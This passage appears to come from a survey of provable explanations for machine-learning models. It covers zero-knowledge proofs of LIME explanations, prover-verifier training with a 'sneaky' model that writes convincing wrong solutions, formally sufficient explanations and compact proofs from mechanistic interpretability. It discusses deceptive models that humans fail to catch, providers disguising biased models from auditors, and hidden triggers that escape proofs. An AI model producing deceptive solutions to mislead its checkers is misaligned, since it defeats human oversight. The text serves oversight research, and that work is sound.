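The adversary in this approach is a dishonest provider. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that the law could require a hiring system, for example, to have high completeness and soundness, and that an auditor could test soundness with her own Morgana. She would have to trust that her Morgana is as capable as the provider's Merlin, that $\kappa$ is small, that her test data resemble real applicants and that the provider really uses the system she tested. The guarantee mostly doesn't cover an attacker who manipulates inputs, because Morgana can hide parts of real inputs but can't change pixel values.

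### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

A bank that keeps its model secret can make decisions with one model and explain them with another, or replace the model after an audit. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-part cryptographic method to rule out both.

The first is a *commitment*, a short string that the bank calculates from the model's weights and publishes. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but the bank can't later claim that it came from different ones.

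The second is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which is complete and sound and reveals nothing except that the claim is true. The wine test gives an idea of how this is possible, because the friend learns that the wines differ but not how. Here the claim is that the bank calculated a LIME explanation correctly from the weights in the envelope.

For each decision, the customer sends her application and a random number. The bank adds its own random number, which it committed to earlier, and a fixed formula turns the sum into the altered inputs that LIME needs, so neither side can pick inputs that suit it. The bank then proves that the committed model produced the outputs for these inputs and that LIME's linear model fits those outputs almost as well as possible.

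For the last step, the bank supplies an easily checked lower limit on the error score of any linear model, so the proof doesn't have to repeat the slow search for the best one. If the bank's linear model scores 5.02 and the limit is 5.00, no other linear model can beat it by more than 0.02.

Yadav and colleagues tested this on three public datasets about income and credit, using 300 altered inputs per explanation. They also tested a variant called BorderLIME. If an applicant is far from the decision boundary, all the altered inputs may get the same decision, so LIME has no differences to explain. BorderLIME first looks for the closest point with the opposite decision and explains the model there. The table gives the average overhead for neural networks, using versions of both methods that don't weight altered inputs by distance.

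| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

With the slowest version of ordinary LIME, each proof took about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was 13 KB in size. Checking takes so little computing that any customer could do it. Producing proofs for 1,000 decisions, at 1.17 minutes each, would take the bank almost 20 hours on a 64-processor server like the one used in the experiments, without deliberate parallel computing. The models were also tiny. The networks had 16 units in each hidden layer and a few hundred weights in total, and the random forests had five or six trees, so these times are a poor guide to how long proofs would take for a large model.

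A valid proof doesn't show that the explanation is informative. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank can train a model to give biased decisions with innocent-looking explanations, and that their method can't prevent this. If the bank committed to one of Slack and colleagues' disguised models, it could produce a valid proof that LIME gives race a weight of zero. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof of how the bank trained its model. Other researchers have developed such proofs, but Yadav and colleagues' system doesn't include one.

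The bank may also choose LIME's settings before it commits to them. Changing the width alone can change the explanation. Unless a regulator has fixed the width in advance, the bank could pick one that gives an explanation it likes, then prove that it computed that explanation correctly.

ExpProof therefore stops a dishonest provider from swapping models or miscalculating explanations, but it doesn't stop one who designs the model to mislead. The customer has to trust the cryptography, the software that checks the proof, and the bank's choice of model and settings. An input attacker can still manipulate the explanation by changing the input, and the bank's proof for that input would still be valid.

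The commitment may be more useful than the explanation. If an auditor inspected the weights and confirmed that they match the published string, customers could use the bank's proofs to check that the inspected network made their decisions.

### Training language models to write checkable solutions

When a language model solves a problem, a reader might check the claim that the solution is correct. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) calls a solution *legible* if its reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors. Legibility differs from faithfulness because a legible solution lets the reader verify the answer even if the solution doesn't reflect how the model found it.

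Researchers at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging the highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

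They then trained the model against a much smaller language model that acted as the checker. Each round had two stages:

1. The checker learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The large model learned to convince the checker in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for solutions that were correct and convincing, and in the *sneaky* role for solutions that were incorrect and convincing.

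The sneaky role resembles Morgana. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this game has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness are both perfect. The proof allows solutions from any possible function, and real training is not guaranteed to reach such an outcome, so the evidence that the method works is experimental.

The checker became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky models to attack it, and these needed more training to succeed in later rounds. After the first round, none of them fooled a checker a hundredth the size of the large model within 8,000 training steps, but some still fooled a checker a thousandth the size until the fifth round. Training became unstable when the checker was 10,000 times smaller than the large model, and a checker as large as the model didn't become more robust over the rounds.

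The errors also became subtler. In one sneaky solution from a later round, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs \$50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 and rounds this up to four gallons, which makes each person's share \$100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each should pay \$75.

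In the main human study, 75 people had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful role's solutions over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before the training, and the model solved substantially more problems than before. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

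This is good evidence that people can check the model better when it is meant to give correct solutions. The incorrect solutions in the main study were mistakes made in the helpful role, not attempts to deceive. A pilot study with ten people tested the sneaky solutions, and people's accuracy fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot was flawed, because everyone saw the rounds in the same order over about a month and could have learned or become tired. But if the result is right, the training that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces deceptive solutions that people are worse at detecting.

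The method is aimed at deceptive models, and it offers some protection against those that resemble the sneaky models used in training. It gives no worst-case guarantee, since a different model or a longer attack might succeed. Relying on it also requires trusting that people can detect the same errors as the small checker. The training needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues used only school maths, and they expect the method to be less relevant where correct answers are too hard or expensive to obtain.

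They suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and training a second to rewrite its solution for the reader. They also worried that training a model's own reasoning to look convincing could make it hide its intentions. Kim and Lee (2026) built a two-model system of this kind in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver to be correct, then train a "translator" to put its solutions into a checkable form without changing the answers. They report more legible solutions with no loss of accuracy, but leave tests with human readers to future work. The translated solution may let a reader confirm the answer, but it is a post-hoc explanation, and the solver could have reached that answer in a completely different way.

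## Explanations that prove a model's output cannot change

A sufficient explanation is a set of input features that provably forces the model's output, so nobody can change the output without changing at least one of them. This shows part of what the model based its answer on, which a reader can't learn just by confirming that the answer is correct.

### What the proof has to cover

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input and $S$ a set of its features. $S$ is a sufficient explanation of the model's output at $x$ if

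$$\text{for all } z \text{ with } z_S = x_S:\; f(z) = f(x).$$

Here $z$ is any possible input, and $z_S = x_S$ means that $z$ and $x$ have the same values for the features in $S$. The set of all features always meets this condition, so researchers look for small sets. An explanation is *minimal* if dropping any one of its features would break the guarantee. It is a *smallest* explanation if no sufficient explanation has fewer features.

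For example, suppose a model has three features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if

$$3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 \ge 3.$$

At the input (1,1,1), the score is 6. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 keeps the score at 3 or more, whatever the other features are, and so does fixing both $x_2$ and $x_3$ at 1. Fixing only $x_2$ guarantees a score of at least 2, and fixing only $x_3$ guarantees at least 1, so neither is enough alone. The minimal explanations are therefore $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$, and $\{x_1\}$ is the smallest.

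This definition is very demanding for images. If every pixel outside $S$ can take any value, an adversary can draw a different object there, so $S$ may have to include most of the image. Researchers often let the other features change only by up to a distance $\epsilon$:

$$\text{for all } z \text{ with } z_S = x_S \text{ and } \max_i |z_i - x_i| \le \epsilon:\; f(z) = f(x).$$

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes this version as more feasible, but the explanation depends on $\epsilon$. Suppose the three features in the example can be any real numbers. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the score can fall from 6 to 3 at most, so the output can't change and the empty set is a sufficient explanation. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, the score could fall to 2.4, but fixing any one feature keeps it at 3 or more. With $\epsilon = 1$, the minimal explanations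 are again $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$.

If a model is very robust at some input, its explanation for that input may be empty. An empty explanation is the strongest guarantee possible, but it does not show which features matter.

### Finding an explanation with a verification tool

One can test a set $S$ of features by fixing their values, letting all the others vary by up to $\epsilon$, and using a verification tool to check whether the output stays the same throughout this region. This is a local robustness check with some of the features fixed. The tool proves that the output stays the same, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

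The standard way to find a minimal explanation is a deletion algorithm:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Free one feature, in addition to those already free, and ask the tool whether the output can change.
3. If the tool proves that it can't, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Go on to the next feature until each has had one turn.

In the example with values of 0 and 1, suppose the algorithm starts with $x_1$. With $x_2$ and $x_3$ fixed, the score is at least 3, so $x_1$ stays free. Also freeing $x_2$ would allow the input (0,0,1), which has a score of 1, so the algorithm fixes $x_2$ again. Freeing $x_3$ along with $x_1$ would allow (0,1,0), which has a score of 2, so $x_3$ stays fixed. The result is $\{x_2, x_3\}$. In the opposite order, the algorithm frees $x_3$ and $x_2$ and ends with $\{x_1\}$. Both sets are minimal, but only $\{x_1\}$ is the smallest.

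Testing each feature once is enough, because if freeing a feature allows the output to change, freeing it later, when more features are free, will also allow the output to change.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out that features can be irrelevant individually but critical together, so it is unsound to test each one separately and then free all those that pass, even though this would be faster. In the example, freeing any single feature leaves the output at 1, so this shortcut would free all three. But the input (0,0,0) has a score of 0.

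The tool may also stop without finding a proof or a counterexample. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) gives an example with a small network that takes nine measurements from a breast cancer dataset. The tool proves that the first five can vary together. It finds a counterexample for the sixth, runs out of time on the seventh, proves that the eighth can vary along with the first five, and runs out of time on the ninth. The algorithm keeps the sixth, seventh and ninth fixed.

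This explanation is still sufficient, because the tool has proved that the six free measurements can't change the output, even together. But it may not be minimal, since a longer run might have freed the seventh or ninth. Inconclusive answers can make an explanation larger than necessary but never false. If every answer were inconclusive, the explanation would be the entire input, which is sufficient but useless.

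De Palma and colleagues propose separating the features that the tool has shown to matter from those it couldn't decide. When the tool can't decide a feature, their algorithm lets that feature vary in later tests too, which enlarges the search region and makes counterexamples easier to find. In the breast cancer example, the tool now finds counterexamples for the sixth, eighth and ninth measurements, and only the seventh remains undecided. The explanation has four features instead of three, but the reader can see which of them have been shown to matter.

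### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an altered input that gets a different output. In the three-feature example, altering any single feature of (1,1,1) doesn't change the output. Setting $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0 changes it, and so does setting $x_1$ and $x_3$ to 0. Setting $x_2$ and $x_3$ to 0 leaves the score at 3, so the output stays the same. The minimal sets of features that can flip the output are therefore $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3\}$.

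Each of these flip sets shares a feature with each of the explanations, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$. They must overlap because an explanation guarantees that the output can't change while the explanation's features stay fixed. If a flip set shared no feature with an explanation, someone could change the output by altering only the features in the flip set, which would break that guarantee.

Conversely, a set that contains at least one feature from every flip set is a sufficient explanation, because it never leaves a whole flip set free. So the minimal explanations are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every flip set, and the minimal flip sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every explanation. Anyone with a complete list of either the minimal explanations or the minimal flip sets can calculate the other.

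*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) credits Ignatiev and colleagues with proving this duality in 2020 and traces the idea to Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved a related duality in 2019, but *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) treats it as a separate result because it concerns explanations that aren't tied to one input. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves that the duality for single inputs also holds within a distance $\epsilon$.

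Because of this duality, an attacker who wants to flip the output has to alter at least one feature in every sufficient explanation, so a defender only needs to protect the features of one. If a lender confirms $x_1$ with a source the applicant can't influence, false statements about $x_2$ and $x_3$ can't turn an approval into a refusal.

These explanations can also help attackers. To show that an explanation is minimal, the tool has to find an adversarial example for each feature in it. A provider who publishes these examples as evidence is publishing working attacks. If a minimal explanation contains any features, the model isn't robust at that input within the chosen $\epsilon$.

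### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

Most of this research concerns ReLU networks, in which each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. If the state of every unit is known, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse. But 20 units have about a million combinations of states, and for 230,000 units the number of combinations has over 69,000 digits.

Verification tools rule out many combinations at once, but they sometimes still need an enormous search. Deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so you can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

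The deletion algorithm needs one such decision per feature, or 784 for a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit. It finds a minimal explanation, but not necessarily a smallest one, which could be any of the $2^{784}$ sets of pixels.

There are many sets to consider, and checking whether even one smaller explanation is sufficient is itself a hard verification problem. Finding a smallest explanation is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, one level above NP. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) explains that, as a result, under standard assumptions, even someone who got an instant answer to every verification question would need exponentially many answers in the worst case.

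The duality offers one way to reduce the work. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) describes collecting the flip sets and then calculating the smallest set that overlaps with all of them. That calculation is also NP-hard, but existing solvers can often do it, and this approach is often faster than searching for the smallest explanation directly.

These results concern the worst case over all networks, so they don't rule out fast methods for particular ones.

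### How large a network the tools can handle

In 2023, Wu and her colleagues presented VeriX, which combined the deletion algorithm with a verification tool, and tested it on handwritten digits, traffic signs and images from a camera on an aircraft's wing. *VeriX* (Wu, 2024) compares the method with Anchors, which selects parts of an image by sampling. For one "keep right" sign, replacing the background outside the parts Anchors had selected made the network classify the sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. Sampling had missed this error, whereas VeriX's proofs cover every change within $\epsilon$.

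According to De Palma and colleagues, VeriX and its successor VeriX+ could find provably minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units. Their program, FaVeX, is faster because it starts by testing features in groups and reuses results from earlier tests. On a network with 20 units, FaVeX took 21 seconds per digit, while testing the features one at a time, as VeriX does, took 183 seconds. The table gives their averages for handwritten digits.

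| ReLU units | $\epsilon$ | Pixels in the explanation, out of 784 | Time per image | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds | 100 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds | 100 |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes | 10 |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes | 3 |

The distance $\epsilon$ also increases down the table, so network size isn't the only reason the explanations grow. Three images are too few for a reliable average.

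For the two larger networks, the figures include pixels for which the tool stopped without an answer. In the largest network, it found counterexamples for 207 of the 457 pixels. The ordinary deletion algorithm did worse on that network, taking about four hours per image and returning 452 pixels without a counterexample for any of them, so nobody could tell which were necessary.

FAME, the method by Boumazouza and colleagues, is designed to free many features at once without the unsound shortcut. It uses the predicted class's lead as a limit on how much the freed features could lower the score in total. In the three-feature example, the score of 6 is 3 points above the threshold. Freeing $x_1$ can lower the score by up to 3 points, $x_2$ by up to 2 and $x_3$ by up to 1. Any group whose maximum reductions add up to at most 3 points is safe to free together, so FAME can free either $x_1$ alone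 or both $x_2$ and $x_3$.

In a neural network, how far a feature can shift the output toward a wrong class can depend on the other features. FAME therefore calculates linear bounds that may overstate these shifts but never understate them. A group of features is safe to free, meaning its values can vary without changing the prediction, if its total bounded shift is too small to close the predicted class's lead over any wrong class. The method can miss other safe groups. FAME frees the features with the smallest bounded shifts first.

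On a small convolutional network for digits, this took 5.6 seconds and gave explanations of 122 pixels on average, while VeriX+ took 57 seconds and gave 160. VeriX+ guarantees a minimal explanation, but a minimal explanation isn't always a smallest one, as $\{x_2, x_3\}$ shows. A method with looser bounds can therefore still find a smaller one. FAME's explanations were smaller than those of VeriX+ on three of the four networks in the main experiment and larger on the other, so Boumazouza and colleagues overstate the result when they call it consistent.

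They also tested FAME on a residual network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 1,024 pixels each. The network has five convolutional layers, and $\epsilon$ was 2/255, or two brightness levels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only 5.5 pixels on average, because the bounds were too loose. Repeated rounds limit how many additional pixels can vary at once, which tightens the bounds. They freed 476 pixels in about 32 minutes per image.

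For the complete procedure, however, Boumazouza and colleagues report only 241 free pixels on average. The last step should only add free pixels, so the two averages may have been calculated over different images. The explanation contains either 53% or 76% of the photograph, depending on which figure is right.

De Palma and colleagues tested networks with up to 17 million parameters, which they acknowledge are small compared with those in many real applications. The largest was trained to be easy to verify. They tested only ReLU networks, which are easier to verify, and say that extending the method to other architectures at scale will require better verification techniques.

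### Networks designed for short explanations

A neural additive model avoids most of these difficulties by giving each feature its own small network and adding up the outputs:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

The features don't interact, so the budget method becomes exact. Bassan and colleagues use a verification tool to determine how far each feature's small network can shift its output towards the opposite decision within $\epsilon$, with only enough precision to rank the features by that shift. Freeing the features with the smallest shifts first leaves as few fixed as possible, so the result is a smallest explanation and not just a minimal one. The algorithm finds how many features it can free by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers, so it needs only a few tests of the complete model.

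They compared this with the deletion algorithm on three datasets, taking the features first in their listed order and then in order of how sensitive the output is to each.

| Data | Smallest explanation | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
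| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The explanations are short enough for a person to read. The method was faster on two datasets and slower on HELOC, a set of credit data.

Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, which provide no proof. This cut the time to between 5 and 7 seconds and produced shorter explanations, with about three features, but the verification tool could confirm only 31% of them as sufficient on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC. A plot of a feature's effect based on samples can miss a narrow dip that changes the decision, even though additive models are considered easy to interpret because people can plot each feature's effect.

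A purely additive model can't represent interactions, such as a drug that is harmful only in combination with another. Refaeli and colleagues let each small network take several features. They prove that finding a smallest explanation then becomes $\Sigma_2^P$-hard again, even if the number of features per network is capped at a constant.

If the features fall into small groups with no interactions between groups, the algorithm can treat each group as a unit and still find a smallest explanation. In tests on nine datasets, the method's explanations contained between 2% and 31% of the features on average. They were shorter than those of the deletion algorithm on every dataset, and the method was fastest on seven. On German credit data, it took about four minutes and kept 31% of the features, while the two versions of the deletion algorithm took 27 and 51 minutes and kept 55% and 66%.

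The other way is to impose a stricter requirement than sufficiency, under which a feature can take a different value in each small network that uses it. Suppose $x_2$ enters two networks, whose outputs are -2 and 3 if $x_2$ is 0, and 3 and -2 if it is 1. The sum is 1 in both cases, so the algorithm could safely free $x_2$. But the stricter requirement also covers the impossible sum of $-2-2 = -4$, so the algorithm keeps $x_2$ fixed. The resulting explanations are still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. They were shorter than those from both versions of the deletion algorithm on only four of the nine datasets.

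### The same output may be the wrong one

A sufficient explanation guarantees that the output stays the same, but the output may still be wrong. If a network classifies a stop sign as a 60 km/h speed limit sign, a tool can give a valid proof that certain pixels force this mistake.

The definition also treats all changes of output alike. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) objects that confusing a stop sign with a 60 km/h sign is far more dangerous than confusing it with a "no passing" sign. In its method, ViTaX, the user names one dangerous wrong class, and the program ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between that class and the correct one. The program then looks for the largest group of top-ranked pixels that can vary by up to $\epsilon$ without making the dangerous class overtake the correct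 one.

Such a result is useful if one mistake matters much more than the others. But the meaning of the explanation is reversed, since the highlighted pixels may vary while all the others stay fixed. The proof therefore doesn't cover an attacker who changes other pixels. In the version that Wang and colleagues evaluated, the proof also doesn't exclude a third class, so the network might classify the stop sign as something other than a stop sign or a speed limit.

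Large explanations are also hard to read. A person can learn little from an explanation with 457 of 784 pixels about why the network classified an image as a particular digit. Even VeriX's smaller explanations for digits are scattered over the background. Wu explains this with an image of a 2, where the network also has to check that certain background pixels aren't white, because otherwise the digit could be a 0 or a 3. That is probably a faithful account of what the network needs, but people don't recognise digits this way. De Palma and colleagues suggest looking at the pixels with counterexamples. In one of their images, these pixels point to a recognisable change from one digit to another.

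The region can also leave out realistic attacks. With $\epsilon = 2/255$, each colour value can change by at most two of its 255 steps. A white sticker on a dark part of a traffic sign changes some pixels by almost the full range, so the proof doesn't cover it. A larger $\epsilon$ would cover more attacks, but the explanation would usually have to include more pixels.

The fixed features also have to stay exactly the same for the proof to apply. Two photographs of the same sign from the same camera differ slightly in almost every pixel, so a proof about one photograph may not cover the next. The definition suits tables of data better, since two applicants can have identical entries. Even then, a proof for an income of 52,000 euros doesn't automatically cover someone who earns 53,000. To state a rule for all incomes above a limit, a lender has to prove it for that whole range.

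### Which adversaries the guarantee stops

A sufficient explanation protects against an input attacker who can't alter the features it includes and can alter the others only within the region. This assumption about the attacker is realistic when a lender verifies some facts about an applicant and takes the rest on trust. It is less realistic for images, where an attacker who can alter some pixels can usually alter all of them.

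The attacker may still be able to change which explanation the reader sees, as Ghorbani and colleagues did with heatmaps, because a slightly different input can have a different minimal explanation. But both explanations would be true, and each would have its own proof.

A dishonest provider can't pass off an insufficient set as sufficient if the checker has the model's weights and can run a verification tool. The checker can test a given set with one query, without repeating the search for an explanation, though the tool may stop without an answer. She also has to know that the provider uses these weights, which a published commitment like the one in Yadav and colleagues' system could establish.

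The disguises that fooled LIME and SHAP would be much less effective against such a checker. Slack and colleagues' models decided by race on realistic records and by a harmless feature on artificial ones. If changing only a defendant's race produces another realistic record and changes the model's decision, no set of features that omits race can be sufficient, because the proof would have to cover that record too. This holds only if the region covered by the proof is large enough to include the change of race.

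The provider can still choose among several true explanations. Suppose that in the three-feature example $x_1$ means that the applicant is a man, $x_2$ that he has a high income and $x_3$ that he has never defaulted. For a man who meets all three conditions, "high income and no defaults" is a minimal sufficient explanation, and the bank can prove it. But being a man would have been enough alone. A woman with a high income and a past default scores 2 and is refused, while a man with the same record scores 5 and gets the loan. The bank can get the harmless-looking explanation by having the deletion algorithm try to remove $x_1$ first.

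Wu suggests that VeriX could reveal a biased diagnostic model by including skin tone in the explanation. It could, but the model may still use skin tone even if one minimal explanation leaves it out. The omission means only that skin tone can't change this patient's diagnosis as long as the features in the explanation stay the same.

A checker could ask for all the minimal explanations, but there may be too many. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least 11 of its 20 features are 1. For an input where all 20 are 1, any 11 of them form a minimal explanation, so there are 167,960 explanations. The checker would do better to have the tool test directly whether changing the applicant's sex can ever change the decision. If the tool proves that it can't, she has a guarantee about discrimination.

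A deceptive model can't influence a proof about its own weights, because the proof doesn't rely on the model's descriptions of itself. In principle, sufficient explanations therefore hold against this adversary too. However, the networks in these experiments classify small images or rows of a table and are far smaller than a modern language model. A proof about an ordinary input also covers only inputs that share its fixed features and differ in the others by at most $\epsilon$. It therefore doesn't rule out bad behavior set off by a hidden trigger unless the input with the trigger stays within those limits.

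## Proofs built from a network's internal mechanism

A sufficient explanation identifies input features that force an output, but doesn't show how the network computes that output. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to work this out by reverse-engineering the network's learned weights into an algorithm that people can follow. Its explanations often describe a *circuit*, a part of the network's computation that researchers believe produces a given behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require a mechanistic explanation to refer to real parts of the network, describe a step-by-step causal chain and make predictions that a test could refute.

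The usual test is *patching*. Researchers fix everything outside the circuit at constant values, such as zero, and check on a sample of inputs whether the circuit still gives the same outputs as the whole network. A circuit can pass this test and still be wrong about other inputs. Suppose a network takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$x + 10 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9).$$

The second term is zero for every input up to 0.9, so a circuit with only the first term matches the network perfectly on any sample whose inputs are all 0.9 or less. At $x = 1$, however, the network outputs 2 and the circuit outputs 1.

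### Turning an explanation into a lower bound

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation to write a program $C$ that reads a model's weights and outputs a number. They then prove that this number is never higher than the model's accuracy on inputs from a distribution $D$:

$$\text{for every model } M \text{ of this type:}\quad C(M) \;\le\; \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,M(x) \text{ is correct}\,].$$

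The complete proof consists of this general argument and a record of running $C$ on a particular model. The record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so a proof is *compact* if $C$ needs little computation.

A mistaken explanation can make the bound uselessly low but not false, so a checker who has the weights doesn't need to trust the person who supplied the explanation. A program that always outputs 0 would also satisfy the inequality, with almost no computation. At the other extreme, a brute-force program runs the model on every possible input and outputs its exact accuracy.

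Gross and colleagues tested the idea on a task called Max-of-K, in which a model reads $K$ whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. They mostly used $K = 4$, which gives $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The model was a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a single attention head. They trained 151 copies from different random seeds, which were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The brute-force proof takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations. Each extra number would multiply the possible inputs by 64, and brute force was feasible only up to $K = 4$.

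The weights showed that the model solves the task by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by one, so for the input 12, 11, 5, 3, about 77% of the attention goes to the 12. The order of the numbers and a path through the network that bypasses attention both have almost no effect.

### How understanding shortens the proof

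An attention head outputs a weighted average of contributions from different positions. Gross and colleagues use this to prove that if the model is right on certain simple inputs, it is also right on mixtures of them. For example, the input 50, 20, 7, 31 has 50 as its largest number and 31 as its last. If the model is right whenever the other two places hold copies of a single number from the input, such as 50, 20, 20, 31 or 50, 7, 7, 31, then it is also right on the original input.

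The program therefore only has to check about 87,000 combinations of a largest number, a last number and one smaller number, and it can reuse many calculations from one combination to the next. It needs about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and proves that average accuracy is at least 95.3%.

Even shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time. They rely on the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last. For numbers well below the largest, the program assumes the least favourable case instead of examining each one. This reduces the computation to about two million operations but also lowers the bound to 70.2%.

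| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, with simplified attention and bypass path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Two at a time, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging step in the last row reduces a common source of pessimism. Suppose the model adds two quantities that both depend on $y$. If $y = 0$, the first is 0 and the second is 10, and if $y = 1$, the first is 10 and the second is 0. The sum is always 10. A program that minimizes each quantity separately gets 0 for both and proves only that the sum is at least 0, because it has combined two values of $y$ that can't occur together. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the part of the second quantity that depends only on $y$ into the first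 before taking the minimums.

They compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the proof with three numbers, and 100 variants of the shorter kind. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds but left less of the model unexplained, as measured by the number of free parameters still needed to describe its behaviour. That number fell from about a billion for brute force to 16,000 for the proof with three numbers and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter ones.

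The bounds also depended on how well the explanation fitted each model. Several of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on size. Among models with proofs of the same length, those that fitted this assumption better tended to get higher bounds, though the correlation was moderate. The researchers never found a short description of how the model copies a number, and they couldn't substantially shorten that part of the proof. This may be why the further simplifications in the table lowered the bound without reducing the number of operations.

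### Structureless errors

An explanation of a network is never exact, and a proof has to account for the difference between the explanation and the network. Gross and colleagues call the parts that no explanation covers structureless errors, because they look like noise. Each error may be tiny, but if we don't know how the errors combine, a proof has to assume the worst combination.

Suppose one step of a calculation adds up 10,000 errors of size 0.01. The total is 100 if they all have the same sign, but typically about 1 if their signs are random, because they mostly cancel. A proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for 100, so its bound is 100 times too pessimistic. After two such steps in a row, the bound is 10,000 times too pessimistic, and after four, 100 million times.

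This happened even in the one-layer model. The table that determines its attention is a product of several matrices. Gross and colleagues could replace the whole product with a simple approximation with little error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and combined the worst cases, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the accuracy bound became useless. Multiplying the matrices out solves the problem, but it requires the kind of heavy computation that a compact proof is supposed to avoid.

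They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up across layers. If so, better interpretability research would not fix the problem, because a person could understand a network completely and still have no compact proof. A large language model has dozens of layers, so the pessimism in the bound could compound many more times. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who favour using compact proofs to evaluate explanations, acknowledge that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

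### A certain bound on an average

The 95.3% bound is proven, so it has no sampling error, but it applies to average accuracy when all inputs are equally likely. The proof doesn't rule out errors on the remaining 4.7%, about 787,000 inputs, and an input attacker needs to find only one error.

A tighter accuracy bound would rule out a failure on a single secret sequence only if it reached 100%, because a model with that failure is still 99.999994% accurate.

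The proof can still be useful against an attacker if the checker looks at more than the final percentage. Programs of this kind compute their bound by adding up the inputs for which they have proved the answer correct. For each of those inputs, the guarantee holds no matter how likely the input is. A user could in principle accept the model's answer only on those inputs and handle the rest another way.

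### Proofs for other small networks

The Max-of-K model had no *MLP layers*, the layers of ReLU or similar units that contain many of a typical transformer's weights. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to one such layer, in a model that adds two numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 plus 30 is 11. Earlier researchers had described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but had checked the step between them only by trying every input.

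Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. Each of its 512 units contributes one rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two inputs, $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is one of a few frequencies the network has learned. The right-hand side is largest when $c = a + b$, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

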